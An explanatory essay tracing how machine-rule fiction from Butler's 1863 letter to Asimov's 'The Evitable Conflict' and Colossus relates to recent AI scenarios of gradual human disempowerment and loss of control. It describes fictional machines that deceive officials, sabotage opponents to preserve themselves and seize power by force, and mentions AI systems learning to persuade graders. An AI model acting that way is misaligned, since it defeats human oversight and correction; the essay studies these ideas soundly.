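# How stories of machine rule influenced scenarios of gradual human disempowerment by AI

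## What machine-rule stories and gradual AI scenarios are, and how influence is judged

In machine-rule fiction, machines make the decisions that govern a society, often while human officials stay in office. Writers have produced such stories since the nineteenth century. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), for example, super-intelligent Machines run the world economy of 2052 while a human World Co-ordinator holds office, according to COVE's online summary, *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*.

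Since 2019, AI researchers and forecasters have written scenarios that look similar to stories of machine rule. A scenario here is a narrative of a possible future that shows how an outcome could come about, and its author wants readers to judge whether it is plausible. Several of these scenarios describe gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people these systems depended on. This happens without a coup, and officials continue to sign documents.

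The scenarios may resemble the stories because the scenario writers borrowed from them, or because both groups looked at the same ministries and factories and described them in similar ways.

### Machine rule and robot revolt

In machine-rule fiction, the machines hold power because people handed them the work and liked the results. The typical human character is an official with nominal authority, who has the formal right to decide but no longer determines what happens. A robot-revolt plot needs an attack and usually a resistance, but machine-rule fiction can do without either. In *The Terminator* (1984), a robot-revolt story, a military computer network starts a nuclear war and then builds machines to hunt the survivors.

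Writers on AI risk divide in much the same way. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, begins with what it calls the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. Christiano thought failure would probably not look like that and described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" instead. The division is not clean, since the second half of the essay ends in sudden breakdowns. But Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) still sorts the literature into accounts where AI systems rapidly seize control and accounts where the damage accumulates.

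### What a scenario is for

Christiano said he would "tell the story" of how things go wrong, and scenario writers often talk this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), has tried to distinguish scenarios from fiction. His own scenario presents its authors' best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI. In Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), he said that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, while a scenario at least tries to predict. He called most fiction "dangerous to learn from" because its writers are not trying to get reality right.

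In practice, stories and scenarios overlap. Kokotajlo recalled an early workshop at AI Impacts, a small forecasting think tank, where some participants wrote dated timelines and others invented a character and described her day in 2035. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, his co-authors say "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours".

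The clearer difference from fiction such as Asimov's is how the authors treat mistakes. According to the same page, more than a dozen tabletop exercises informed the text and hundreds of people reviewed it. The authors offer $100 for finding an error, and at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario.

A scenario also differs from a forecast, which gives an event a probability or a date that readers can later score. A scenario combines many events, so the whole sequence is less probable than any single event in it. If a scenario has ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the steps before it, the full sequence has a probability of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Kokotajlo accepted this point and called the chance of exactly his scenario extremely small.

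While *AI 2027* was being written, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028. Other team members had later medians. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) explains that the scenario stayed centred on 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and changing it would have been annoying. The year in the title is therefore not the group's central estimate.

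Finally, a scenario has to be more specific than an argument. Someone can argue that a state which no longer needs its citizens' taxes will listen to them less, without mentioning a year or a person. A scenario writer has to say who notices and what they do about it, and critics can attack those details. Jedlička faults two gradual scenarios from 2025 for societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and for feedback that only makes things worse.

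One of his targets is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that gave the idea its name. The charge is a little unfair, because the paper does discuss resistance, arguing that competition eventually displaces those who resist. Whoever is right, the dispute is about how societies behave, so scenario writers have to defend leaving out opposition, even though novelists may omit it for effect.

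### Alignment, control and two kinds of disempowerment

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. A shop might tell its AI assistant to raise customer ratings, and the assistant might learn to refund everyone who complains. Ratings would climb, but the shop would lose money. The rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the same problem in an experiment. Researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at persuading the people grading them without getting more answers right.

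Kulveit and colleagues also use "aligned" to describe institutions. They call an economy or a state aligned when it serves human interests, and they think these systems have done so largely because they could not run without people.

People can lose control suddenly or over decades. A thief who drives off in your car takes it from you suddenly. If you let a navigation app choose every route for ten years, you may find that you can't cross your own town without it, even though you still own the car. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) gives a commercial example of gradual loss, in which the owner of a hammer factory would like to keep the staff but buys robots because a rival is using them to sell cheaper hammers.

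Besides speed, these cases can be sorted by how humans lose control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Most gradual scenarios involve passive loss, which gets less official attention. The loss-of-control section of the 2026 edition concentrates on active cases and mentions passive ones in a footnote.

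*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines human control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone is enough.

The severity of disempowerment depends on what people keep. In relative disempowerment, they stay well off but lose their share of influence. An example is a founder who once owned half of a small firm and now owns one percent of a giant, receiving larger dividends than ever but losing every vote. In absolute disempowerment, people lose so much influence that they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. The founder would then have no dividends to pay the rent and no vote that could change that. Asimov's world of 2052, free of unemployment and war, shows relative disempowerment at most.

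### Three grades of evidence

Claims that fiction shaped the scenarios need sorting by what documents support them. Three grades are enough.

Stated influence means that the author names the story as a source or a comparison. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reports that Alan Turing raised loss of control only once, in a piece that appeared after his death, and that he cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) when he did. More recently, the RealClearBooks article *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* (2025) opens with "The Evitable Conflict", a story in which four computers silently steer the economy.

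Such statements vary in how strongly they show influence. An article that opens with Asimov shows that its writer knew the story, but the writer may have had the idea first and then looked for an illustration. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a much fuller statement about another Asimov story by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky said that after "Runaround" came out in March 1942, he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". This identifies the story, the date and the effect on him, but it comes from a newspaper tribute to Asimov fifty years later, when praise was expected. Minsky also credits Asimov with giving him a lifelong question rather than a plot.

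A story influences a scenario indirectly when the scenario's author cites a later text that names or draws on the story. Bengio and colleagues credit Turing, among others, with raising concerns about loss of control early on, and Turing cited Butler. This connects Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* to a 2026 policy report, though the people who worked on the report may not have read the novel, and each later text may have kept very little of it.

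"Resemblance only" means that a story and a scenario share an image but no document connects them. Most of the similarities readers notice first are of this kind.

The grades describe written evidence and cannot show what anyone was thinking. Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of how historians of ideas trace influences, held that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. Conditions suggested by the historian Quentin Skinner show why. The later author must have known the earlier work, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and could not have reached it alone. Hardly any claim of influence meets the last condition, and Minsky's might not.

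That is a reason for caution, but not for assuming that novels don't influence researchers. *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study, drew on interviews with twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. It found that literature played a part in six areas of their field, including the choice of research focus and the modelling of possible futures. In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you what you research*, Dillon (2022) used that work to argue that literature does more to structure scientific communities than to predict inventions. Twenty interviews cannot show where any particular scenario came from, but they do make it unsafe to treat a missing citation as proof that nobody had read the story, particularly in a field whose papers seldom cite novels.

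### Why resemblance is weak evidence

Two texts can share an image because one author read the other, or because both authors saw the same thing. Machine-rule stories and gradual AI scenarios have at least three plausible common causes, including bureaucracy and automation. Bureaucracy is the most obvious, since ministers were signing papers they had not written, on advice they could not check, long before anyone built a computer. Factory owners, meanwhile, have been replacing workers with machines for as long as machine-rule fiction has existed.

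The last is what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which a delegate knows more than the person who appointed him and serves his own ends. An estate agent on a two percent commission earns only $200 more if your house sells for an extra $10,000, so the agent would rather sell this week than wait a month for a better offer. The same problem, with a machine as the agent and a country in place of the house, gives the outline of a machine-rule plot without drawing on any novel. This is compatible with Chin and colleagues' statement that the potential for people to lose control, as they define it, has existed for a long time.

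A shared image is evidence of borrowing only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the author borrowed it than if the author did not. Suppose a writer who borrows from Asimov has a 60 percent chance of including a powerless official, and a writer who has never heard of him has a 50 percent chance, because powerless officials are common. Someone who thought borrowing was 50 percent likely before seeing the image should then raise that estimate to only about 55 percent.

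A shared odd detail would be much stronger evidence of influence. Asimov's Machines, for example, make small, deliberate errors that ease their opponents out of important jobs. If, in an invented example, one in ten writers who borrowed from Asimov included that detail and only one in a thousand other writers did, finding it would raise the probability of borrowing from 50 to 99 percent. Textual scholars use the same logic when they trace copied manuscripts through shared mistakes.

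### A president who signs what an AI drafts

Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who "ostensibly" decide while AI systems advise them and draft the laws. A single president in that position, signing what an AI drafts, would clearly resemble Asimov's Co-ordinator. Both have nominal authority and depend on machines whose reasoning they cannot follow.

The paper's reference list contains no novels or short stories, so it shows no direct link to Asimov. An indirect link would require the paper to base this point on a cited work that itself draws on Asimov. No such link is known, so the president counts only as a resemblance.

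There is also documentary evidence for a rival explanation, that the scenarios drew on political economy. Jan Kulveit, speaking to CBS News, compared future AI-run countries to oil states, which tend towards authoritarian rule because they do not depend on most of their citizens for taxes. He may also have read Asimov's story, which is still in circulation and which Deseret News (2026) retold for a general audience in March 2026, but its availability is not evidence that he used it.

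To call the president a borrowing from Asimov, a historian would need a text in which one of the authors connects this passage to "The Evitable Conflict" or to *I, Robot*, the collection that reprinted it. A footnote, an early draft that included the Co-ordinator, or an email from the months of writing would be enough. An interview given years later, after readers had pointed out the likeness, would be weaker evidence, because the author might be agreeing with the readers rather than remembering.

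## 1863 to 1966: the stories and what they assume

Asimov's powerless Co-ordinator belongs to a line of machine-rule fiction that goes back to a letter Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer, wrote to a newspaper in 1863. Most writers in that line explain how the machines took over, and their explanations often conflict.

### Butler's successors

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, Butler published an anonymous dialogue for and against Darwin's theory in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in late 1862. In June 1863 the newspaper published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", in which he applied the theory to clocks and steam engines.

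Butler argued that people keep the machines that serve them best and build the next ones from them, so usefulness to humans shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. People also keep adding devices that let machines regulate themselves, and Butler thought these would one day do for machines what intellect had done for us. None of this requires a machine to want power. Every day more people spend their lives tending machines, and eventually the machines hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

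Butler expected the machines to rule people kindly. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better than in his wild state, because the machines would need people to feed and repair them. Near the end of the letter, Butler nevertheless called for the destruction of every machine on earth. He argued that if this was impossible, people's servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, and it is unclear how much of it he meant seriously.

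Butler's letter grew into a novel, *Erewhon*. In the preface to a revised edition, he says the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The narrator visits a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery centuries earlier, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it, *The Book of the Machines*. Its fictional author fears how quickly machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants people to act while they still can.

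He also explains why nobody stops improving machines, a point the 1863 letter barely touched. Machines cannot struggle against each other, so people do it for them. A man who neglects the newest machine falls behind his rivals and may be ruined, so everyone has a private reason to improve machines, even if all would be safer with fewer. By then, people also cannot live without machines. The author reckons that if people lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more, humanity would be extinct in six weeks.

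One of his examples, an engine driver, is an early sketch of nominal authority. The driver can stop the train whenever he pleases, but he only pleases to stop where other people have arranged for him to.

Some Erewhonians are not alarmed by this. They say that domesticated humans would be well fed, that the change will come too gradually to shock anyone, and that most people accept whatever gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. A rival author argues that a machine is only an extra limb, and worries instead that easy living will let the human body waste away. He loses the argument, and the Erewhonians destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, before the machines in *Erewhon* can rule. The civil wars over machinery are said to halve the population.

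### Forster's committees

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is set long after the handover to machines. Nearly everyone lives alone in a small underground room, where buttons summon food, music and a bath. Vashti lectures on music history without leaving her armchair and talks through a glowing plate to her son Kuno on the other side of the world.

This society has a government, whose Central Committee publishes the Book of the Machine, an instruction manual that people come to kiss and pray to. When Kuno asks to become a father, the Committee refuses, and when he finds his own way to the surface, it threatens him with Homelessness, which means death by exposure to the outer air. The Committee can ruin a person's life, but it does not choose where society is going. Forster's narrator explains that its members announce the great changes but no more cause them than kings caused war.

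People lost control of the Machine because they lost the knowledge of how it worked. The engineers who designed it left full directions, and each of their successors mastered a portion of them. As each man came to know his own duties better, he understood less of his neighbour's, until nobody understood the whole Machine. People served it "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", and nobody admitted that it was out of control.

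In Forster's story, Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. When none comes, she threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it takes personal complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She asks whether anyone else has complained, and the Committee refuses to answer. After a while she gets used to the sighs and hears them as part of the melody.

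Then the beds fail to appear all over the world. The Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and the public is touched by its honesty and agrees to wait. The light and air get worse, the communication system goes dead, and the underground cities collapse with their inhabitants inside. None of this results from a plot against humanity. Kuno complains that the Machine proceeds "but not to our goal", and no character identifies any other goal.

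### Humanoids and punched cards

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), the machines arrive as a business. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, walks home past a building that was not there the week before. A sleek black humanoid stands in the window with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." The business employs no human salesmen, and the humanoid already knows Underhill's name. It offers his wife a free trial with no down payment and tells him it is time to discuss liquidating his firm, which cannot compete.

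His customers soon prefer the humanoids, and the humanoids soon do everything. They take their motto about guarding people from harm literally, so they let nobody drive a car or handle a sharp tool, and they decide that anyone unhappy about this needs treatment. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, which covers the story together with Williamson's more hopeful later novel, describes a world where anything dangerous, exciting or new is forbidden. Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, invented the humanoids and has spent decades trying to destroy them. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* notes that these operations remove even the memory of rebellion. Underhill understands this, so he assures the humanoids that he is very happy.

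The most obvious comparison for "With Folded Hands" is Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he had published in the same magazine five years earlier. Troynovant compares them with Williamson's motto. Under the laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, treats the story as an example of science fiction's habit of answering earlier science fiction. That is a critic's reading, and calling it stated influence would require a statement from Williamson.

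Kurt Vonnegut said in a 1973 interview that he had "cheerfully ripped off the plot of *Brave New World*" for *Player Piano* (1952). The machinery came from his job at General Electric, where in 1949 he had watched a computer-operated milling machine cut turbine rotors, work that had needed an expensive machinist. He thought it made perfect sense to let a little box make the decisions, but he added that it was too bad for people who got their dignity from their jobs.

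In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), managers and engineers automate the factories during a third world war, while the workers are away fighting. Engineers record the hand movements of a skilled machinist, Rudy Hertz, and the machines repeat them without him. Ten years after the war, most workers have no jobs to return to. They join the army or a public works corps and live in mass-produced houses across the river from the engineers. A handsome president reads speeches while EPICAC XIV, a computer in the Carlsbad Caverns, decides how much of each product the country should make.

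Unlike Forster, Vonnegut leaves some people with real power. His engineers and managers run the system and profit from it. One of them, Paul Proteus, joins a rebel society, which makes him its figurehead. The rebellion succeeds briefly, and a mob smashes every machine it can find, including useful ones. Before the army has retaken the town, people are happily repairing the wreckage by choice, because they like fixing machines. The scenarios of an automated economy that appeared from 2014 begin from a similar problem, a production system that no longer needs its population.

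### Asimov's four Machines

"The Evitable Conflict," in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), deals with government more than any of these stories does. It is an investigation with little action. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, describes a puzzle to the robot psychologist Susan Calvin in his study, and she solves it.

Each of the four Machines runs the economy of one region of the Earth. Ownership stopped mattering as control passed to them, though nobody abolished it. Byerley says that owners could use their factories only as the Machines directed, "not because men were forced to" but because following the advice was the wisest course and everyone knew it. The Machines are robots, so the First Law binds them, and people trust them for that reason.

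No human can check the Machines for faults, as the director of research tells Byerley when Byerley asks him to look for one. Mathematicians designed a positronic brain, the kind Asimov gives all his robots, to help them design a more complicated one. They used that one to design the next, and arrived at the present Machines after ten such steps.

The puzzle is a handful of small errors. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, a mercury mine in Spain has underproduced, and a food plant in Tientsin is laying men off. None of this matters much, but Byerley fears a return to the age of wars. He says, borrowing from T. S. Eliot, that earlier conflicts faded "not with a bang, but a whimper", and he is not sure the next one would end that way. He secretly has the Machine's steel decision fed back to it with a request to explain the overproduction, and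 it replies that "the matter admits of no explanation."

So Byerley visits the four Vice-Co-ordinators, who describe their jobs differently. Ching, in Shanghai, cheerfully calls his post a sinecure. He says that the Machine does all the work and that waste is under a tenth of one percent of turnover. Byerley points out that it used to be nearer a thousandth of one percent, so it may have risen a hundredfold. Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, says that his people do what the Machine tells them but could manage without it. Madame Szegeczowska of Europe doesn't mind that her region is an economic appendage of the North, because it is peaceful.

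Mackenzie, in Ottawa, insists that the Machine is only a tool. He points to the cotton buyer, who grades a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, listening to it and touching it with his tongue. No chemist knows exactly what the buyer is testing, so nobody can supply the Machine with the data to replace him. Mackenzie also tells Byerley that feeding the Machine false data would not work, since it rejects any figure inconsistent with the rest of its data.

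Byerley reasons that if the Machines do not make mistakes and nobody can feed them false information, somebody must be ignoring their answers. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful Northerners who hate being "the Machine's office-boy". Several of its members are involved in the failures. He plans to outlaw the Society and make every executive and technician swear that they do not belong to it.

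Calvin tells him it won't work, because the Machines' data include each executive's past behaviour, so they already allow for disobedience. To use invented figures, suppose the right output is 100 tons and a director always makes ten percent more than the Machine recommends. The Machine will recommend 91 tons, and he will make about 100. Disobedience therefore can't explain the errors, so the Machines must have intended them.

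She derives the motive from the First Law, which Machines that work for everyone must read as a duty not to harm humanity, or allow humanity to come to harm. Destroying the Machines would do the greatest economic harm, so they protect themselves on our behalf by easing their opponents out of positions of influence. Vrasayana, who runs an iodine plant, gets no warning before a better plant opens in the same city, and ends up working there for less pay. Villafranca, the canal engineer, loses his post after a cave-in. He swears that the Machine's figures were different the first time, but everybody assumes he is making excuses. No one goes hungry, because the First Law allows the Machines to do no more harm than necessary.

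Calvin's solution is elegant, but its support is weaker than it seems. She calls it a guess, based on a lifetime with robots. Her premises come from specialists who have admitted that they cannot inspect the Machines, and Byerley says of each claim only that he "must" believe it. If every apparent mistake may be deliberate, no mistake can count against the theory. A Machine that was slowly going wrong would cause the same delay to the canal. Asimov neither confirms Calvin's theory nor hints that she is mistaken.

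Byerley concludes that the Society was right and that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that "it never had any, really," since people were always at the mercy of economic forces, weather and war. He finds the Machines' control horrible, but she thinks it may be wonderful. Iain M. Banks later took up the same disagreement on a much larger scale in his Culture novels. Calvin is optimistic even though she does not claim to know where the Machines are going. It might be a farming society with fewer people, a caste system or anarchy, and the Machines prefer not to reveal which.

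Byerley, the best-known example of a powerless human official in machine-rule fiction, may actually be a robot, which summaries of the story tend to leave out. In the preceding story, "Evidence", a political opponent accuses him of being one, and Calvin later says she thinks he was.

### One voter, three hours

Asimov returned to the subject in "Franchise" (1955), set during the American election of November 2008, when one citizen stands in for the whole electorate. The economist Tyler Cowen explains the procedure in Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013). Multivac, a computer half a mile long, takes in most of the available information about economic and political conditions and estimates who will win. It can't account for some social influences, so it chooses one representative person and asks them about those.

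In Asimov's story, the person chosen for the 2008 election is Norman Muller, a store clerk from Indiana who does not want the job. University of Sydney's *'Franchise' (1955) by Isaac Asimov* (2025) lists what he has to answer over three hours, including how often he mows the lawn and what he spends on gasoline. That review describes Muller as the only person who votes. Cowen's statement that no one needs to vote is closer to the story, because nobody asks Muller which candidate he prefers. The computer Multivac uses his answers, including his opinion of the price of eggs, to work out who should fill every elected office in the country.

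An old man in the family remembers when computers began predicting the result from early returns on election night. As they improved, they needed fewer returns, until they needed only one voter. Asimov was extrapolating from the 1952 presidential election, when the UNIVAC computer forecast the result on television from a small share of the vote. Each step in the story saves time and money, and no one seizes power or breaks a law along the way.

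When everybody voted, the country could check the computer's forecast against the count, but once the forecast replaces the count, nobody can tell whether Multivac is wrong. Muller does not worry about this. He starts the day afraid that people will blame him for the winner and finishes it proud to have exercised the nation's right to vote. In the run-up to a later real election, The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election* compared Muller with the undecided voter whom pollsters and reporters were looking for.

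### Two books from 1966

In 1966 the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who won the Nobel Prize four years later, published *The Tale of the Big Computer* under the name Olof Johannesson. He wrote it as a history from the far future. Its narrator presents Butler's thesis without alarm, regarding computers as the purpose of evolution and humans as a stage on the way to them.

The takeover in Alfvén's book is administrative. Networked devices let people work and deal with the authorities from home, and offices empty. Scholars then prove that organising a society is too complex a problem for human brains, and people reasonably hand government to computers, which can solve it. Later the whole system breaks down, and most people die because they can no longer feed themselves without computers. The survivors rebuild, and this time the computers can maintain and reproduce themselves, so they will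 not need human repairmen after the next breakdown. The narrator calmly considers whether there is still a reason to keep people.

By contrast, the machine in D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, from the same year, rules openly and by force, although the story begins much like one of Asimov's. Charles Forbin's team builds a computer to control America's nuclear missiles, reasoning that a machine will not panic or start a war by mistake. The engineers seal it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it, and the president gives it control of the missiles and tells the world.

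Colossus then detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a line to it. The two computers soon exchange mathematics their designers cannot follow. The frightened governments cut the line, but restore it after the computers launch missiles. From then on Colossus gives orders. It keeps Forbin under constant surveillance and has people killed for trying to disarm the warheads. It also promises to end war and famine, and tells Forbin that humanity will come to love it.

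Byerley spends a whole story working out whether he is still in charge, while the president in *Colossus* knows within days that he isn't, but knowing this doesn't help him. Jones's book is closer to a robot-revolt story than the others are, but the revolt ends almost as soon as it starts, and the machine goes on to govern.

### The nine assumptions

Nine assumptions recur in machine-rule stories often enough to serve as a checklist for later scenarios. None of these works makes all nine. "The Evitable Conflict" comes closest, with the first eight.

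1. One machine, or a few acting as one, governs. In "The Evitable Conflict" each region has its own Machine, but every one of the four builds the others' decisions into its calculations and they all serve the same end. Butler pictured a whole kingdom of machines, at war among themselves.

2. The machine has a plan. Colossus announces its plan to the world. Forster's Machine has none that anyone can name, and the Central Committee gives way to pressures whose source nobody knows.

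3. Rules built in by its makers bind it. The humanoids of "With Folded Hands" cannot depart from their motto even when the man who wrote it begs them to. The author of *The Book of the Machines* thought it would never be safe to place much trust in the moral sense of any machine.

4. It is competent. "Franchise" only makes sense if a computer really can infer a nation's wishes from one clerk's answers. In "The Machine Stops" the bath water stinks and the artificial fruit goes mouldy well before the end.

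5. The handover was chosen and legal. Alfvén's citizens give up government because they accept a proof that they are bad at it. Consent is thinner in Williamson, where people can accept a free trial but cannot send the humanoids back. Forster mentions a Great Rebellion, whose dead still lie around the exits to the surface, so somebody must have objected.

6. Officials stay in post. *Player Piano* has its president, who looks the part and decides nothing. Williamson's humanoids, by contrast, leave no work for anybody.

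7. People are kept comfortable. In his 1863 letter Butler promised them the life of a well-treated horse. Vonnegut doubted that this would be enough: his displaced workers have houses and appliances, and they riot.

8. Someone discovers the truth. Calvin does so in "The Evitable Conflict", from an armchair. Sledge knows the truth about the humanoids from the start and loses it on an operating table. In "Franchise" there is no secret to find, since every voter understands the system and most of them seem to like it.

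9. Technology then stands still. In the years after Kuno's escape, Forster's civilisation goes through two great developments, the abolition of respirators and the return of religion, and neither is an invention. The writers agree least on this one. Alfvén's computers go on improving after the catastrophe, and Asimov has his Eastern Region bring new strains of yeast into production every month.

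## 1950 to 2008: early warnings cite the stories, then warn against relying on them

About a year after Asimov published "The Evitable Conflict", the mathematician Alan Turing said in a radio talk that we should expect machines to take control one day, and he named *Erewhon*. Norbert Wiener and Bill Joy later wrote about the same danger and also named the stories they had in mind. After 2000, two writers on AI risk argued that stories were a bad guide to the future.

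### Turing on *Erewhon*

Turing (1951) gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* as a talk on The '51 Society, a BBC programme made in Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. The archive at King's College, Cambridge, holds two typed versions and dates them only to about 1951.

Turing spends most of the talk defending the idea that a machine could learn to think, and turns to the consequences at the end. He says intellectuals would oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs, but would have plenty to do trying to keep up with them. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concludes that at some stage we should expect them "to take control, in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon.'"

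Turing acknowledged this influence himself, and he had also listed the chapters that make up *The Book of the Machines* in the bibliography of his best-known paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). But he took little from Butler beyond the conclusion. The danger in *Erewhon* comes from human competition and dependence, whereas Turing's machines take control because they are cleverer than we are. Turing does not discuss who would hold office afterwards or whether anyone would mind. Scenarios of gradual disempowerment are closer to Butler's reasoning than to Turing's.

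### Wiener and the governing machine

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, came to the subject of government through chess. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised in 1954), he discusses a suggestion by Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a chess-playing machine might lead to one that evaluates military situations and picks the best move. Wiener thought this a real and imminent danger. He also saw a problem with machines that learn, because a builder can set a rule either as a constraint, which the machine cannot break, or as a preference, which it sometimes can. Unless the rules of chess are constraints, the machine may turn without notice into one that does a completely different task. Wiener saw that engineers would have to make a rule binding, whereas Asimov could simply decree in his stories that the First Law binds his Machines.

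He then quotes a long passage from Dominique Dubarle's review of his earlier book, *Cybernetics*. Dubarle was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. Le Monde printed the review on 28 December 1948 under a headline about the *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls it a dystopia from the birth of computing.

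Dubarle imagines a machine that collects information about production and markets, combines it with the average psychology of human beings, and works out what will probably happen next. A larger version might cover every political decision, in one country or worldwide. It could work with probabilities, as the machines that aimed anti-aircraft guns already did. Dubarle treats government as a game in the mathematical sense, with very many players and incomplete rules. The state that owns the machine is the best-informed player at every level, so it would never have to send soldiers. It could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. A farmer, for instance, could join the plan or try to outguess a state that has a better forecast of next year's prices.

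Dubarle did not expect this soon. People react to their situation, which changes the rules of the game while the machine is still calculating. His example was the Gallup poll's failure in the 1948 American election. He thought the game could become stable in only two ways. A skilled player might exploit the ignorance of the masses, or people might have enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges. Asimov and Alfvén both imagined a voluntary handover like the second, and their narrators are fairly calm about it. Dubarle thought it could produce a world state where the masses are statistically happy, "a world worse than hell for every clear mind". He calls the state the "supreme co-ordinator", which recalls Asimov's World Co-ordinator, but no document connects the two.

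Wiener thought the machine was far too crude to take over by itself. He feared that a person or group would use it to control everyone else, or that politicians would manage people just as mechanically without it. He thought officials on both sides of the Cold War already formed something like a governing machine by applying game theory, with no single computer in charge.

At this point Wiener says he is underlining Butler's warning, since the machines in *Erewhon* conquer mankind by using people as their organs. This use of Butler is slightly odd, because Butler has people serving machines, whereas Wiener feared that some people would use machines to dominate others. Wiener also tells his readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously. He says nobody in Butler's day understood automata, so the remarks in *Erewhon* are figures of speech rather than science.

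Wiener used older tales to explain how obedient machines could still do harm. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for a sum of money and receives exactly that amount from his son's employer, as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Wiener compares the paw to a decision-making machine that cannot learn and takes every instruction literally. The father wishes for money as a proxy for a better life, but his wish doesn't mention his son's safety. For machines that do learn, Wiener used the angry djinnee that a fisherman releases from a bottle in the *One Thousand and One Nights*. Such a machine need not make the decisions we would have made, or even ones we could accept.

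These machines included what Wiener called "machines of flesh and blood", the bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations that use people as cogs and levers. So the idea that an institution can go wrong in the same way as a badly instructed machine was in print by 1954, and the gradual scenarios depend heavily on it.

Wiener also wrote short stories, which are the subject of a French study, *N. Wiener et W. Norbert*. When his Russian translator asked whether cybernetics was a new science or a new fiction, he answered that he was "sufficiently prejudiced to believe that it is a new science". Vonnegut borrowed from him in the novel *Player Piano*, where Paul Proteus credits Wiener by name for the idea that machines would devalue routine mental work.

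### A passage by Kaczynski

During a conference in the autumn of 1998, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) writes that one passage in it troubled him most. Readers learned only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He began showing the passage to friends and watching their reactions when they found out who had written it.

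Kurzweil had taken it from Kaczynski's manifesto, which The Washington Post (1995) printed in September 1995. Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, and considers two outcomes.

In one, the machines make all their own decisions. Kaczynski argues that this doesn't require people to hand over power or machines to seize it. As society becomes more complex and machines more intelligent, people let machines make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human to make. By then people depend on the machines so completely that switching them off "would amount to suicide".

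In the other outcome, people keep control of the machines, but a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. If the elite is ruthless, it might kill everyone else. If it is soft-hearted, it would look after them, making sure that each person had a wholesome hobby and that anyone dissatisfied got "treatment". Kaczynski thought people living this way might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

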